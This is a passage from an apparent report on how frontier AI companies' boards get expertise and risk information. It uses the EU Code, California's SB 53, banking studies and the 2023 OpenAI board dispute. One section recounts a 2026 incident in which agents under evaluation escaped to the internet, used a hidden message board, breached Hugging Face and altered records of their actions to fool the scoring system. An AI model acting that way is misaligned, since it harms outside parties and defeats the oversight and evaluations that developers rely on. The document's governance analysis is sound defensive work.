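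### Nothing in the AI rules requires this knowledge

Commitment 8 of the EU Code sets no test of technical knowledge for directors. Its indicative qualifications apply only to testers, and Measure 8.2 entitles directors to information but doesn't require them to understand it. Larkfield could appoint a committee of three members who had never seen an evaluation and still meet every condition. The AI Office might object that such a committee wasn't "appropriate for the systemic risks", but it would be relying on a general phrase.

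The White House accord also lacks a knowledge requirement. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) calls only for the board committee to be independent. Yet the committee's job is difficult because the accord doesn't specify a single testing methodology, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each committee may therefore receive results from a different kind of test, and will have to judge the method as well as the score.

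The Seoul commitments do not require directors to be technically competent. California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act let developers decide what the people who govern safety need to know. Under SB 53, a company would have to follow a competence rule only if its own published framework included one.

### What EU law asks of other directors

EU law demands much more of directors in other industries. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers organisations such as power companies, transport operators and hospitals. Article 20 requires member states to make sure that management bodies approve their organisation's cybersecurity measures, oversee them and can be held liable for certain breaches (European Union, *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*). Members of these bodies must also take training so that they know enough to identify and assess cybersecurity risks (DLA Piper, 2025).

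The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) addresses the risk that information and communication technology (ICT) at banks, insurers and other financial firms fails or comes under attack. Article 5(4), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*, requires directors to actively keep up "sufficient knowledge and skills to understand and assess ICT risk" and its effect on the firm, including through regular training in proportion to the risk. Florence School of Banking and Finance's *Digital operational resilience starts at the top* takes this to mean that directors must invest time in learning.

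DORA also requires certain financial firms to have specialists attack their live systems at least every three years, and those specialists must show expertise in this kind of testing. These firms therefore need both competent testers and directors who understand the subject, while the AI Code sets a competence standard only for testers.

Banking law contains the broadest duty. Article 91 of the Capital Requirements Directive requires each director of a bank to have enough knowledge, skills and experience for the job, and the directors together to understand the bank's activities and main risks. The European Central Bank (ECB) assesses candidates for the boards of the largest banks and can reject them. Skadden's *ECB Mandates Board Expertise in Addressing ICT and Security Risks* (2024) summarises the ECB's expectations on technology.

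| Rule | Knowledge required | Training |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 20 | Enough to identify cybersecurity risks and assess how the organisation manages them | Compulsory for members of the management body |
| DORA, Article 5(4) | Enough to understand and assess ICT risk and its impact on the firm | Regular and specific, in proportion to the risk |
| Capital Requirements Directive, Article 91 | Individually, enough for the job; collectively, enough to understand the bank and its main risks | The bank must pay for induction and training |
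| ECB expectations for banks | All directors understand ICT and security risk, and at least one non-executive has recent practical expertise, with five years suggested | At least once a year |
| EU Code for AI models | No test for directors | None required |

If a hospital group buys access to Larkfield's model, the group's directors probably have to train in cybersecurity under NIS2. Larkfield's model can attack hospitals, yet Larkfield's directors don't have to learn anything about cybersecurity unless another law covers the company.

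Cybersecurity training is easier to legislate for than training in frontier AI risk, because it has established courses, certificates and a large profession to teach it. There is no agreement on what a course on frontier AI risk should contain. Lawmakers could still set a general duty and let the content develop, since NIS2 and DORA don't contain a syllabus either. Even the UK government's voluntary code for boards, the *Cyber Governance Code of Practice one page summary*, asks directors to take training to improve their own cyber literacy.

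### Who sits on the committees

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the most technical membership on public record. Zico Kolter, its chair, and Paul Christiano are AI researchers. The other members since 2024 are Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora and is a former chief technology officer of Facebook; Paul Nakasone, who led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former president of Sony Entertainment.

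Neither member of Anthropic's safety and risk committee comes from machine learning. Vas Narasimhan of Novartis is a physician, and Chris Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors before working in the White House. A strict test of technical knowledge might exclude both.

That would be a mistake in Narasimhan's case. A drug company's chief executive has to decide whether to sell a product based on limited trials, knowing that some side effects will appear only after millions of people have taken it. Few machine learning researchers have made decisions like that. He probably lacks a sense of how a model test can go wrong, but that is easier to teach than the experience he already has.

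Outside the AI industry, directors don't rate their own knowledge highly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* brings together several surveys:

- Two-thirds of directors told the accounting firm EY in 2025 that their boards didn't know enough about AI.
- In 2026, 23% described themselves as fluent in AI, according to the Conference Board, a business research group.
- The consultancy Protiviti and the recruitment platform BoardProspects found in 2026 that 26% of directors discussed AI at every board meeting.
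- In 2025, 27% had formally added AI governance to their committees' charters, according to the National Association of Corporate Directors.

These figures mostly describe companies that buy AI, so they can't show how much the directors of Google or Meta know. They are also self-assessments. A director who uses a chatbot every day may call herself fluent without knowing what an evaluation measures, and Kolter might hesitate to call himself fluent in parts of his own field. Still, if most directors find AI difficult when they only oversee its use, a frontier developer can't assume that an experienced director will learn about frontier risk on the job.

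### Four ways to bring in expertise

Boards are already trying to fill gaps in their technical competence. *Recent Developments for Directors*, by Thompson, Halverstam and colleagues, describes companies that recruit directors with AI skills, list those skills in their public filings, pay for continuing education and take advice from outside experts. Nearly half of Fortune 100 boards have also given AI oversight to a specific committee. The paper's advice is for large companies in general, but Larkfield has the same options.

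A board could appoint an expert director, such as a former AI tester from a government institute, who could vote and follow up evasive answers on the spot. But a single expert might know a great deal about cyber-attacks and little about biological weapons.

An adviser whom the committee hires for ten days a year would be cheaper and easier to replace. Larkfield could use one specialist for hospital software and another for biology. But advisers don't know the company well, so they may not realise that an important document is missing from the ones they receive.

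Training all five directors would take perhaps two days a year. It could teach everybody, including the founders' allies, to read the page of results above, but it would not enable them to notice that the testers had chosen the wrong test.

The most ambitious option is **independent technical staff**. Two engineers would work for the committee, with access to the model and a share of the chips, and could repeat the 20 attempts 200 times. In *Board 3.0* (2019), the law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon proposed something similar for large companies generally. They wanted some directors to have the time, information and staff that private equity funds use to monitor the companies they own. Two engineers would be a significant expense for Larkfield, which has 200 employees, but not for Google. The risk is that the engineers become a rival safety team and the committee starts to manage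 the work it is supposed to oversee.

Larkfield should probably start with yearly training and an adviser, and add an expert director when a seat opens. The larger developers should also give their committees staff.

### What happened at banks

Banks offer the best evidence on whether expert directors reduce risk, because the 2008 financial crisis tested many of them at once.

Harald Hau and Marcel Thum compared the biographies of nearly 600 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks with the banks' losses in the financial crisis. Banks whose supervisors had less financial experience tended to lose more. Many of the least experienced boards belonged to state-owned banks, which differed from private banks in other ways, so inexperience may not explain all the losses.

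Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of the strength of each bank's risk management, which included whether the independent directors on its risk committee had banking experience. Banks that scored high before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and a lower risk of extreme losses. The index also included factors such as the chief risk officer's status and pay and how often the risk committee met, so the study supports strong risk management overall but can't show that expert directors alone would have helped.

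Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson measured how many of the independent directors at American banks had financial expertise. Banks with more of these experts took more risk before the financial crisis and performed worse during it. The researchers concluded that the experts had supported the extra risk because it looked profitable for shareholders at the time. They found no sign that powerful chief executives had chosen friendly experts.

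None of these studies is an experiment. Banks chose their own directors, and a bank that planned to take more risk may have looked for people who understood it. But the American result fits the earlier example in which an early release was good for shareholders and bad for society. Knowledge helps directors pursue whatever goal they already have. At a frontier AI company, an expert who holds a large block of shares may be better at explaining why the risk is worth taking. A competence requirement without limits on financial interests could therefore make things worse.

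### Should competence be compulsory?

Supporters of requiring technical knowledge on boards argue that directors who can't understand the evidence have to trust the people who produced it, whom they are supposed to oversee. They add that EU law already accepts this reasoning for banks and hospitals, and that a model able to attack hospitals is no less dangerous than a failure in a hospital's own computers. Both points are convincing. It is less clear that companies will appoint technically competent directors only if the law forces them to, since OpenAI appointed Kolter and Christiano without any such rule.

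One objection is that there are too few experts, and that most of them have ties to the industry. Christiano, for example, has past links to both OpenAI and Anthropic's trust. The Code also seems to allow for a shortage of testers, since a signatory that searches early and can't find a qualified outside evaluator may go ahead without one, as long as it takes the added uncertainty into account. Appointing experts to boards also leaves fewer to test models or advise regulators.

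The shortage of technical experts is a good argument against requiring three machine learning researchers on every committee, but a weak one against requiring one person with recent practical experience of testing or security. If there are about 15 companies at the frontier, they would need about 15 such people, some of whom could come from universities, government institutes and firms that test the security of banks.

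Another objection is that the other directors will defer to the expert. Suppose a professor of machine learning joins Larkfield's committee. The former hospital director, who used to ask why a filter had failed, now waits to hear what the professor thinks, and the discussion ends if he is satisfied. In practice, the three-member committee then relies on one person's opinion, which may be wrong.

Committee members defer to their expert often enough that a charter should plan for it. The expert could speak last, and the other members could send their questions to management before the meeting. Requiring a minimum of knowledge from every member would help more, because people find it easier to disagree with an expert when they can follow the argument. Banking law sensibly sets a standard for each director as well as for the board as a whole.

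The remaining objection is that boards need judgement and reliable evidence more than technical skill. CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that the boards that govern AI well will be those that ask the right questions and insist on evidence, not necessarily those with the most sophisticated technology committees. It quotes Nora Denzel, the lead independent director of the chipmaker AMD, who wants boards to ask who owns the outcome, what controls are in place and what evidence shows that they work.

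These are good questions, and Larkfield can answer all of them from its page of results. The head of safety owns the tests, the filter is in place, and the evidence is that it blocked 990 of 1,000 requests. A director with excellent judgement but no technical knowledge would be satisfied, although the model may already be over the threshold. To use her judgement here, she needs to know that 20 attempts are too few and that an attacker can try again, which she could learn in an afternoon.

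People who disagree about how much technical expertise directors need are closer than they seem, since few of them want every director to have a doctorate or would be happy with directors who can't read a table of results. The ECB's approach to technology at banks is a reasonable model for frontier AI. It asks for basic knowledge from every director, yearly training, and at least one non-executive with recent practical experience. This would leave room on a committee for a former hospital director who is the only member who knows how long a hospital takes to install a software fix.

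A regulator could check basic technical understanding without an exam by asking each of Larkfield's directors, before a vote on a release, to write down one test result that would change their mind. Directors who can't think of one don't understand the evidence well enough to approve the release.

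## How risk information reaches the board

Directors who know which test result would change their minds still need someone to report it to them. Escalation means passing risk information up to people with the authority to act on it. In the last step within a company, executives, or someone bypassing them, inform the directors.

Suppose Larkfield's monitoring system raises an alert at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. One customer's account has sent 4,000 requests in an hour, many of them about software that runs hospital ventilators. The engineer on call sees that the account belongs to a security firm, assumes the firm is testing the software for a client, and closes the alert. She may be right, but if she is wrong, the directors will probably learn of the problem from a hospital rather than from their own staff.

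### What an escalation rule has to settle

A rule such as "escalate serious concerns promptly" wouldn't help the engineer, because she has already decided this concern isn't serious. A rule she could use would specify six things.

- **The trigger.** A tired person should be able to check it without judging how bad things are. "An account asks for working attacks on medical devices" is a better trigger than "a serious incident".
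- **The sender.** The rule names one person and a deputy. If everyone may send the report, each may assume that somebody else has.
- **The recipient.** "The board" doesn't answer the phone on a Saturday, but the chair of its committee might.
- **The deadline.** The clock should start when anyone at the company learns of the trigger. If it starts when managers agree on what happened, a long disagreement delays the report.
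- **The form.** One page can cover what happened, what the company doesn't know yet, what it has done and what it wants the directors to decide.
- **The directors' next step.** They might have to acknowledge the report, meet or record why they won't, and set a date for the next one. Without this, a warning can reach the directors and change nothing.

A warning is also less likely to reach the directors if it has to pass through more people. Suppose it goes from the engineer to her team leader, the head of product, the chief executive and then the committee. If the engineer and the three managers each pass on 80% of the bad news they know about, the committee hears 41% of it (0.8⁴), although nobody is especially secretive. If the engineer reports to the head of safety, who reports to the committee, the committee hears 64% (0.8²).

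Larkfield needs more than one kind of report, because no single set of answers suits every situation. It might adopt the following rules.

| | Routine report | Urgent report | Report that bypasses management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The calendar | A listed event, such as a model under test reaching the internet without permission | A concern that managers have ignored or that is about them |
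| Sender | Head of safety | Head of safety, or the senior person on call | Any employee, auditor or outside evaluator |
| Recipient | The whole committee | The committee's chair, who tells the others | The committee's chair or the head of internal audit |
| Deadline | A week before each quarterly meeting | 24 hours | None for the sender, but the sender gets an answer within a month |
| Form | The same measures every time, so that directors can see a trend | One page of facts and gaps | Whatever the sender has, anonymously if they wish |
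| Directors' next step | Ask questions and record the answers | Decide whether the activity should stop | Have somebody outside the chain check the claim |

Companies tend to put most of their effort into the routine report, which is also the one directors see most often. It is useful for slow problems, such as a filter that gets a little worse each month. It is nearly useless for sudden ones, such as a break-in, and a manager who is the problem will not use it to report himself.

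### Fast deadlines for regulators, none for directors

Under Measure 9.3 of the EU Code, in the text by Samwald and colleagues, a signatory must send the AI Office a first report on a serious incident within a period that depends on the harm. The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company can exceed it only in exceptional circumstances. The last column below shows how often a board that meets every 90 days would meet within that period, if incidents fall evenly across the quarter and the company notices them at once.

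| What the model led to, or probably led to | First report to the AI Office | Chance that the board meets by then |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2% |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days | 6% |
| A person's death | 10 days | 11% |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | 17% |

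On the same assumptions, directors who hear about incidents only at quarterly meetings wait 45 days on average. The wait ranges from one day, for an incident the day before a meeting, to 89 days, for an incident the day after, and every wait in between is equally likely. The average is nine times the regulator's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach. If the company finishes its board papers ten days before each meeting and nobody adds late news, the average wait rises to 55 days and no incident reaches the directors within five days.

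The AI Office also gets an update at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. If a breach happened the day after a board meeting, the AI Office could receive the first report and two updates before the board met again.

Commitments 8 and 9 of the Code set no deadline for telling directors about an incident. Measure 8.1 requires someone to assure the supervisory function, or another suitable independent body, that the company's risk processes are adequate. An annual audit report could meet that requirement even if the company never mentioned a recent break-in. A company that signs the Code should therefore add a sentence to its own rules requiring that the committee's chair receive every incident report no later than the AI Office does. This adds almost no work, because somebody has to write the report anyway.

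Commitment 9 doesn't specify whose knowledge determines when a company "becomes aware" of its model's involvement. If Larkfield's engineer understood on Saturday that the requests were an attack, but her managers didn't learn of it until the following Friday, Larkfield may already have missed a five-day deadline. The recitals justify keeping records in advance by warning that information about what led up to an incident is often scattered through a company and can disappear before the company notices the incident. That is an equally good reason for a short reporting line to the top of the company.

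Under the Code, incidents that do no harm have no reporting deadline of their own, but a near miss can oblige a signatory to reassess its safety framework or update its Model Report. Directors would want to hear about near misses too, because by the time something qualifies as a serious incident, less of the harm can be prevented.

### What California requires companies to pass on

California's SB 53 has a rule about informing directors, but it covers only staff disclosures and the company's responses to them. Under the statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, a large developer must give certain employees a reasonable way to report anonymously within the company that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's rules for frontier developers. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and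 response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors.

If an employee alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share the matter with that person, but the other officers and directors must still receive it. Suppose Larkfield were large enough for the law to apply, and a tester reported that the head of research, who sits on the board, had told her to delete a bad result. The company could leave him out, but his co-founder, the chief executive, would still get the report and might tell him about it. The statute also doesn't specify who runs the channel, so Larkfield would have to make sure that the head of research doesn't.

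These employees are the ones responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Larkfield's testers would qualify, but the sales manager who noticed unvetted accounts might not. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that all employees can most likely use the channel to report a violation of the law, but only the smaller group can use it to report catastrophic risks. A company can easily let all employees use it for both.

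Outside evaluators are in a worse position. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that lawmakers cut protections for them at the last minute. If an evaluator believes management is ignoring a dangerous finding, a non-disclosure agreement can stop them from taking it to a regulator or even to the company's own board. A board can remove this obstacle without waiting for lawmakers by requiring every evaluation contract to let the evaluator speak to the committee without management's permission. The White House accord gives its board committees reports from outside auditors, but the most awkward finding may be removed before a report reaches them. Desai (2026), whose firm sells audits of this kind, warns in *Schellman CEO* of developers that dispute a finding or push to narrow its scope.

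The law's other deadlines are for reports to the state. A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, but these provisions don't require the directors to see it.

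SB 53's civil penalty covers missing or false documents, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. The rule on informing directors is in a different part of California law, the Labor Code, so a company that failed to pass on a disclosure would probably avoid this penalty unless its framework included the same commitment. Delaware's duty of oversight, which requires a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, may therefore give companies a stronger reason to pass disclosures on. SB 53 doesn't specify what directors must do after reading a disclosure.

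### An audit function that answers to the board

Even when directors receive every report on time, they can still have only management's account of the risks. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes that developers set up an internal audit function, as most listed companies already do. This is a team inside the company that provides assurance and reports directly to the board, usually through the audit committee, rather than to senior management. A group of engineers who check each other's tests and report to the head of research wouldn't qualify.

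Directors depend on executives for information, and the executives may tell them only what they want to hear. Schuett therefore divides the work between a chief risk officer, who tells the directors how large the risk is, and a head of internal audit, who tells them how far to believe the chief risk officer. At Larkfield, the head of safety would report that the filter blocked 99% of attack requests, and the auditor would report that the head of safety's own team had written all the test requests in an afternoon.

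Schuett expects that auditors could find risk management that doesn't work, including tests the company never ran and results developers played down because they wanted to release the model. They could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. This matters most for promises to pause, since a pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors could attend the relevant meetings, interview participants and read the documents to see whether the company had treated the process as a formality.

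The second benefit of internal audit is a better-informed board, and the third is a contact for whistleblowers. If an engineer thought a model showed early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatened to fire him for mentioning it, he could go to the auditors. They are independent of the research lead but inside the company, so he wouldn't have to reveal sensitive information to outsiders. Schuett concedes that this isn't a typical job for internal audit.

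Schuett also describes three limits. First, audits slow work down because executives and researchers have to answer questions, and a serious finding could delay a release by weeks or months. He thinks such a delay would be good for society and possibly for the company, since rushed launches can be costly. For example, Google's parent lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. Second, senior managers can informally capture the auditors, even if the auditors are formally independent. Third, the arrangement depends on the people involved, and few candidates understand both auditing and frontier AI. He suggests hiring some auditors to train in AI and some AI governance specialists to train in auditing.

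The proposal rests on evidence from other industries. Studies have linked internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but the link may exist because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Schuett had no AI developer to study, because in 2023 none appeared to have an internal audit function. Most of the frameworks that SaferAI scored in 2025 still didn't mention one.

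An audit of escalation would be a sensible first job for such a team. The auditors could take the 20 most worrying alerts of the past year and trace each one upward, noting who learned of it, when, and what they did. Gomez and colleagues sort the information auditors might need into structural, procedural, operational and technical, and warn that access to technical information creates a security risk. Tracing alerts mostly requires organisation charts, incident records and interviews, which fall into the first three categories, so Larkfield could let an outside auditor do it without giving him access to its code.

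### What OpenAI's directors didn't know in 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 because, it said, he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Helen Toner, a director who left after his return, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had, for example, learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes on several occasions, so they could hardly tell how well those processes worked.

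OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that he was disappointed to see Toner return to these issues and pointed to an outside review. He and Larry Summers, another new director, also rejected the former directors' claims in The Economist. They argued that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. This argument is about how much the launch mattered and doesn't settle whether anyone should have told the board. OpenAI has said that Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and that he had no financial interest in it.

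The law firm WilmerHale conducted the review, which involved dozens of interviews and more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

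This finding and Toner's account could both be right, though people often treat the finding as a rebuttal of Toner. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive because they can't rely on what he tells them about safety, even if no particular product worries them.

Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that while he was the company's chief scientist and a director he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it to the three outside directors as a disappearing message because he feared a leak, and he did not show it to Altman. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever acknowledged that he hadn't checked some of it with the people concerned.

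The testimony supports parts of both accounts. Senior people believed the board was getting a false picture, and the directors acted on claims that nobody had verified. The directors normally got their information from Altman, the chief executive. Two executives who went around him had to improvise a way to reach the board, and the directors had nobody neutral to check what they were told. An internal auditor could have compared the claims with the documents and asked Altman for his answer before the vote. But Schuett, who discusses the case briefly, thinks it is hard to tell what, if anything, an audit function would have changed.

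### Eight weeks at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI now has a board committee that can halt releases, and an incident in the summer of 2026 tested whether information reaches such a committee. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI published its account on 26 August in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and journalists have reported some of the earlier dates.

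According to Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, an internal team noticed in late May that models under test had reached the open internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the next warning, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

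| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI is on record as knowing |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Models under test reach the internet | An internal team |
| 27 June | An alert leads to the agents' message board | On-call staff, who let the evaluation continue |
| 4 July | The agents' heavy activity takes down an internal file service | Not stated |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, revoked the agents' credentials and told the supplier about a flaw | Presumably those who did the repairs |
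| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach without knowing whose agents caused it | Anyone who read the announcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | Staff who handled the inquiry |
| 19 July | Another alert points to unusual activity inside OpenAI | Responders, who see no link to Hugging Face |
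| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and makes the connection | Responders |
| 21 July | OpenAI takes responsibility in public | Everyone |
| 24 July | OpenAI announces that its Safety and Security Committee is overseeing the review | The committee, by this date at the latest |

The dates of the outage and repair come from a timeline by OpenAI. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) took similar dates for 16 to 20 July from a talk the company gave at a security conference. The statement about the committee appeared in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

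The first warning and the start of the break-in were 46 days apart, and the second warning and the end of the break-in were 16 days apart. OpenAI then took a week to find out that its own agents were responsible. Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’* cites a Reuters report that by then Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and the FBI had heard about it. By 23 July, OpenAI had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, a spokesperson said in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

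None of these accounts shows when the directors first heard. In its report's section on the initial response, OpenAI says that teams from across the company reported regularly to "executive leadership", and it doesn't mention directors. The statement of 24 July shows only that the committee was involved four days after the company made the connection. The committee may have heard within an hour on 20 July. It may also have known about the May and June warnings, but nothing public suggests that it did. It also isn't clear why staff who knew about the message board apparently didn't alert the executives in charge of security.

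The outside investigation doesn't settle this either. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Those dates exclude the warnings of May and June and the week in which the company worked out what had happened. Their 91 pages cover how the agents behaved. No outsider has published a study of who told whom.

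OpenAI admitted that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. The on-call staff didn't know what the agents would do two weeks later, and a test of hacking ability produces suspicious activity by design. This is a reason not to leave the decision to report to them. If the company had required staff to tell the committee's chair within three days of any unauthorised internet access by a model, she would have known by 29 May, 43 days before the break-in. She might not have stopped the tests, but she could have asked why they were continuing.

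It is also unclear whether any regulator's deadline applied. If the Code covered the breach and OpenAI became aware of its role on 20 July, the first report was due on 25 July. But an unreleased research model carried out most of the breach, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover such a model. In California, most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or damage on a huge scale, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside an evaluation designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. According to METR and Redwood, the agents altered records of their own actions to fool the scoring system. The evaluation was designed to test hacking, not deception, so the definition arguably fits, though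 OpenAI could dispute every part of it.

A board told only what the law requires the company to report might therefore have heard nothing about one of the industry's most important safety failures so far.

### Reports that bury the important ones

Some directors would say they already receive too many reports. Schuett cites research on "assurance fatigue", which boards can suffer when several auditors, evaluators and compliance teams each report to them without coordinating. Directors may then read later reports less carefully.

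A loose trigger for reports to the committee makes the problem worse. Suppose Larkfield's monitoring raises 1,000 alerts in a quarter, of which two are real attacks. If staff send the committee both attacks and 5% of the false alarms, the directors get 52 reports, 50 of them false. After enough of these, they will stop calling emergency meetings. If staff instead report only the alerts they are sure about, the directors may get one report and miss the other attack, which could be the one that reaches a hospital.

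Alerts could exhaust directors, but a short list of events is much less likely to. In the roughly six weeks between late May and early July, OpenAI had perhaps three events that a sensible list would have included: models on the internet, a hidden message board, and an internal service that failed because of the agents' activity. Everything else can go into the routine report as a count, with one line on any alert open for more than 30 days.

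Schuett recommends that assurance providers use the same terms and thresholds and send joint reports where appropriate. This would save directors reading time, but if the head of safety merges the auditor's findings with her own, the directors lose the auditor's independent view. It is safer to let the auditor edit the joint report or to present the two conclusions side by side.

### Written warnings as evidence

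Lawyers also worry that shareholders will ask to see a written warning after an attack, because it shows that the directors knew about the risk. A cautious lawyer may advise Larkfield's head of safety to telephone the committee instead of writing to it.

The worry is realistic, and companies already manage their records with lawsuits in mind. OpenAI's report says the company retained technical experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to assist its outside lawyers. Companies often do this after a breach because it can help them keep parts of an investigation confidential. It doesn't necessarily prevent disclosure, and OpenAI still published 37 pages. But if a company routes everything through its lawyers, its reports may contain no opinions, including the opinion that something is dangerous.

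Avoiding written records protects directors less than it seems to. Minutes that didn't mention food safety counted against Blue Bell's directors. Companies also have to create many of these records regardless of what they tell the board. A Code signatory must keep its documentation of a serious incident for at least five years, and a large developer in California must send monthly updates on its investigation to a staff member who makes a disclosure. If the safety team's files contain a warning the directors never saw, it will look as though the reporting system failed or the directors chose not to know.

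Once directors receive a written warning, they have to respond. A director who reads a warning about 40 unvetted accounts, asks for a deadline and checks on it three weeks later has created evidence in her own favor. The legal risk falls mainly on directors who read the warning and do nothing.

The objection applies more strongly to the person who writes. An engineer who puts "this could kill patients" in an email knows that a court may read it aloud, and she may soften the sentence or leave it out. A fixed form helps her because it has fields for the time, the facts, the gaps and the action taken, and she doesn't have to volunteer a prediction. Larkfield's lawyer can then advise the directors on the company's legal position in a separate, confidential letter. The one-page report should stay factual and record when each person in the chain first learned of the problem.
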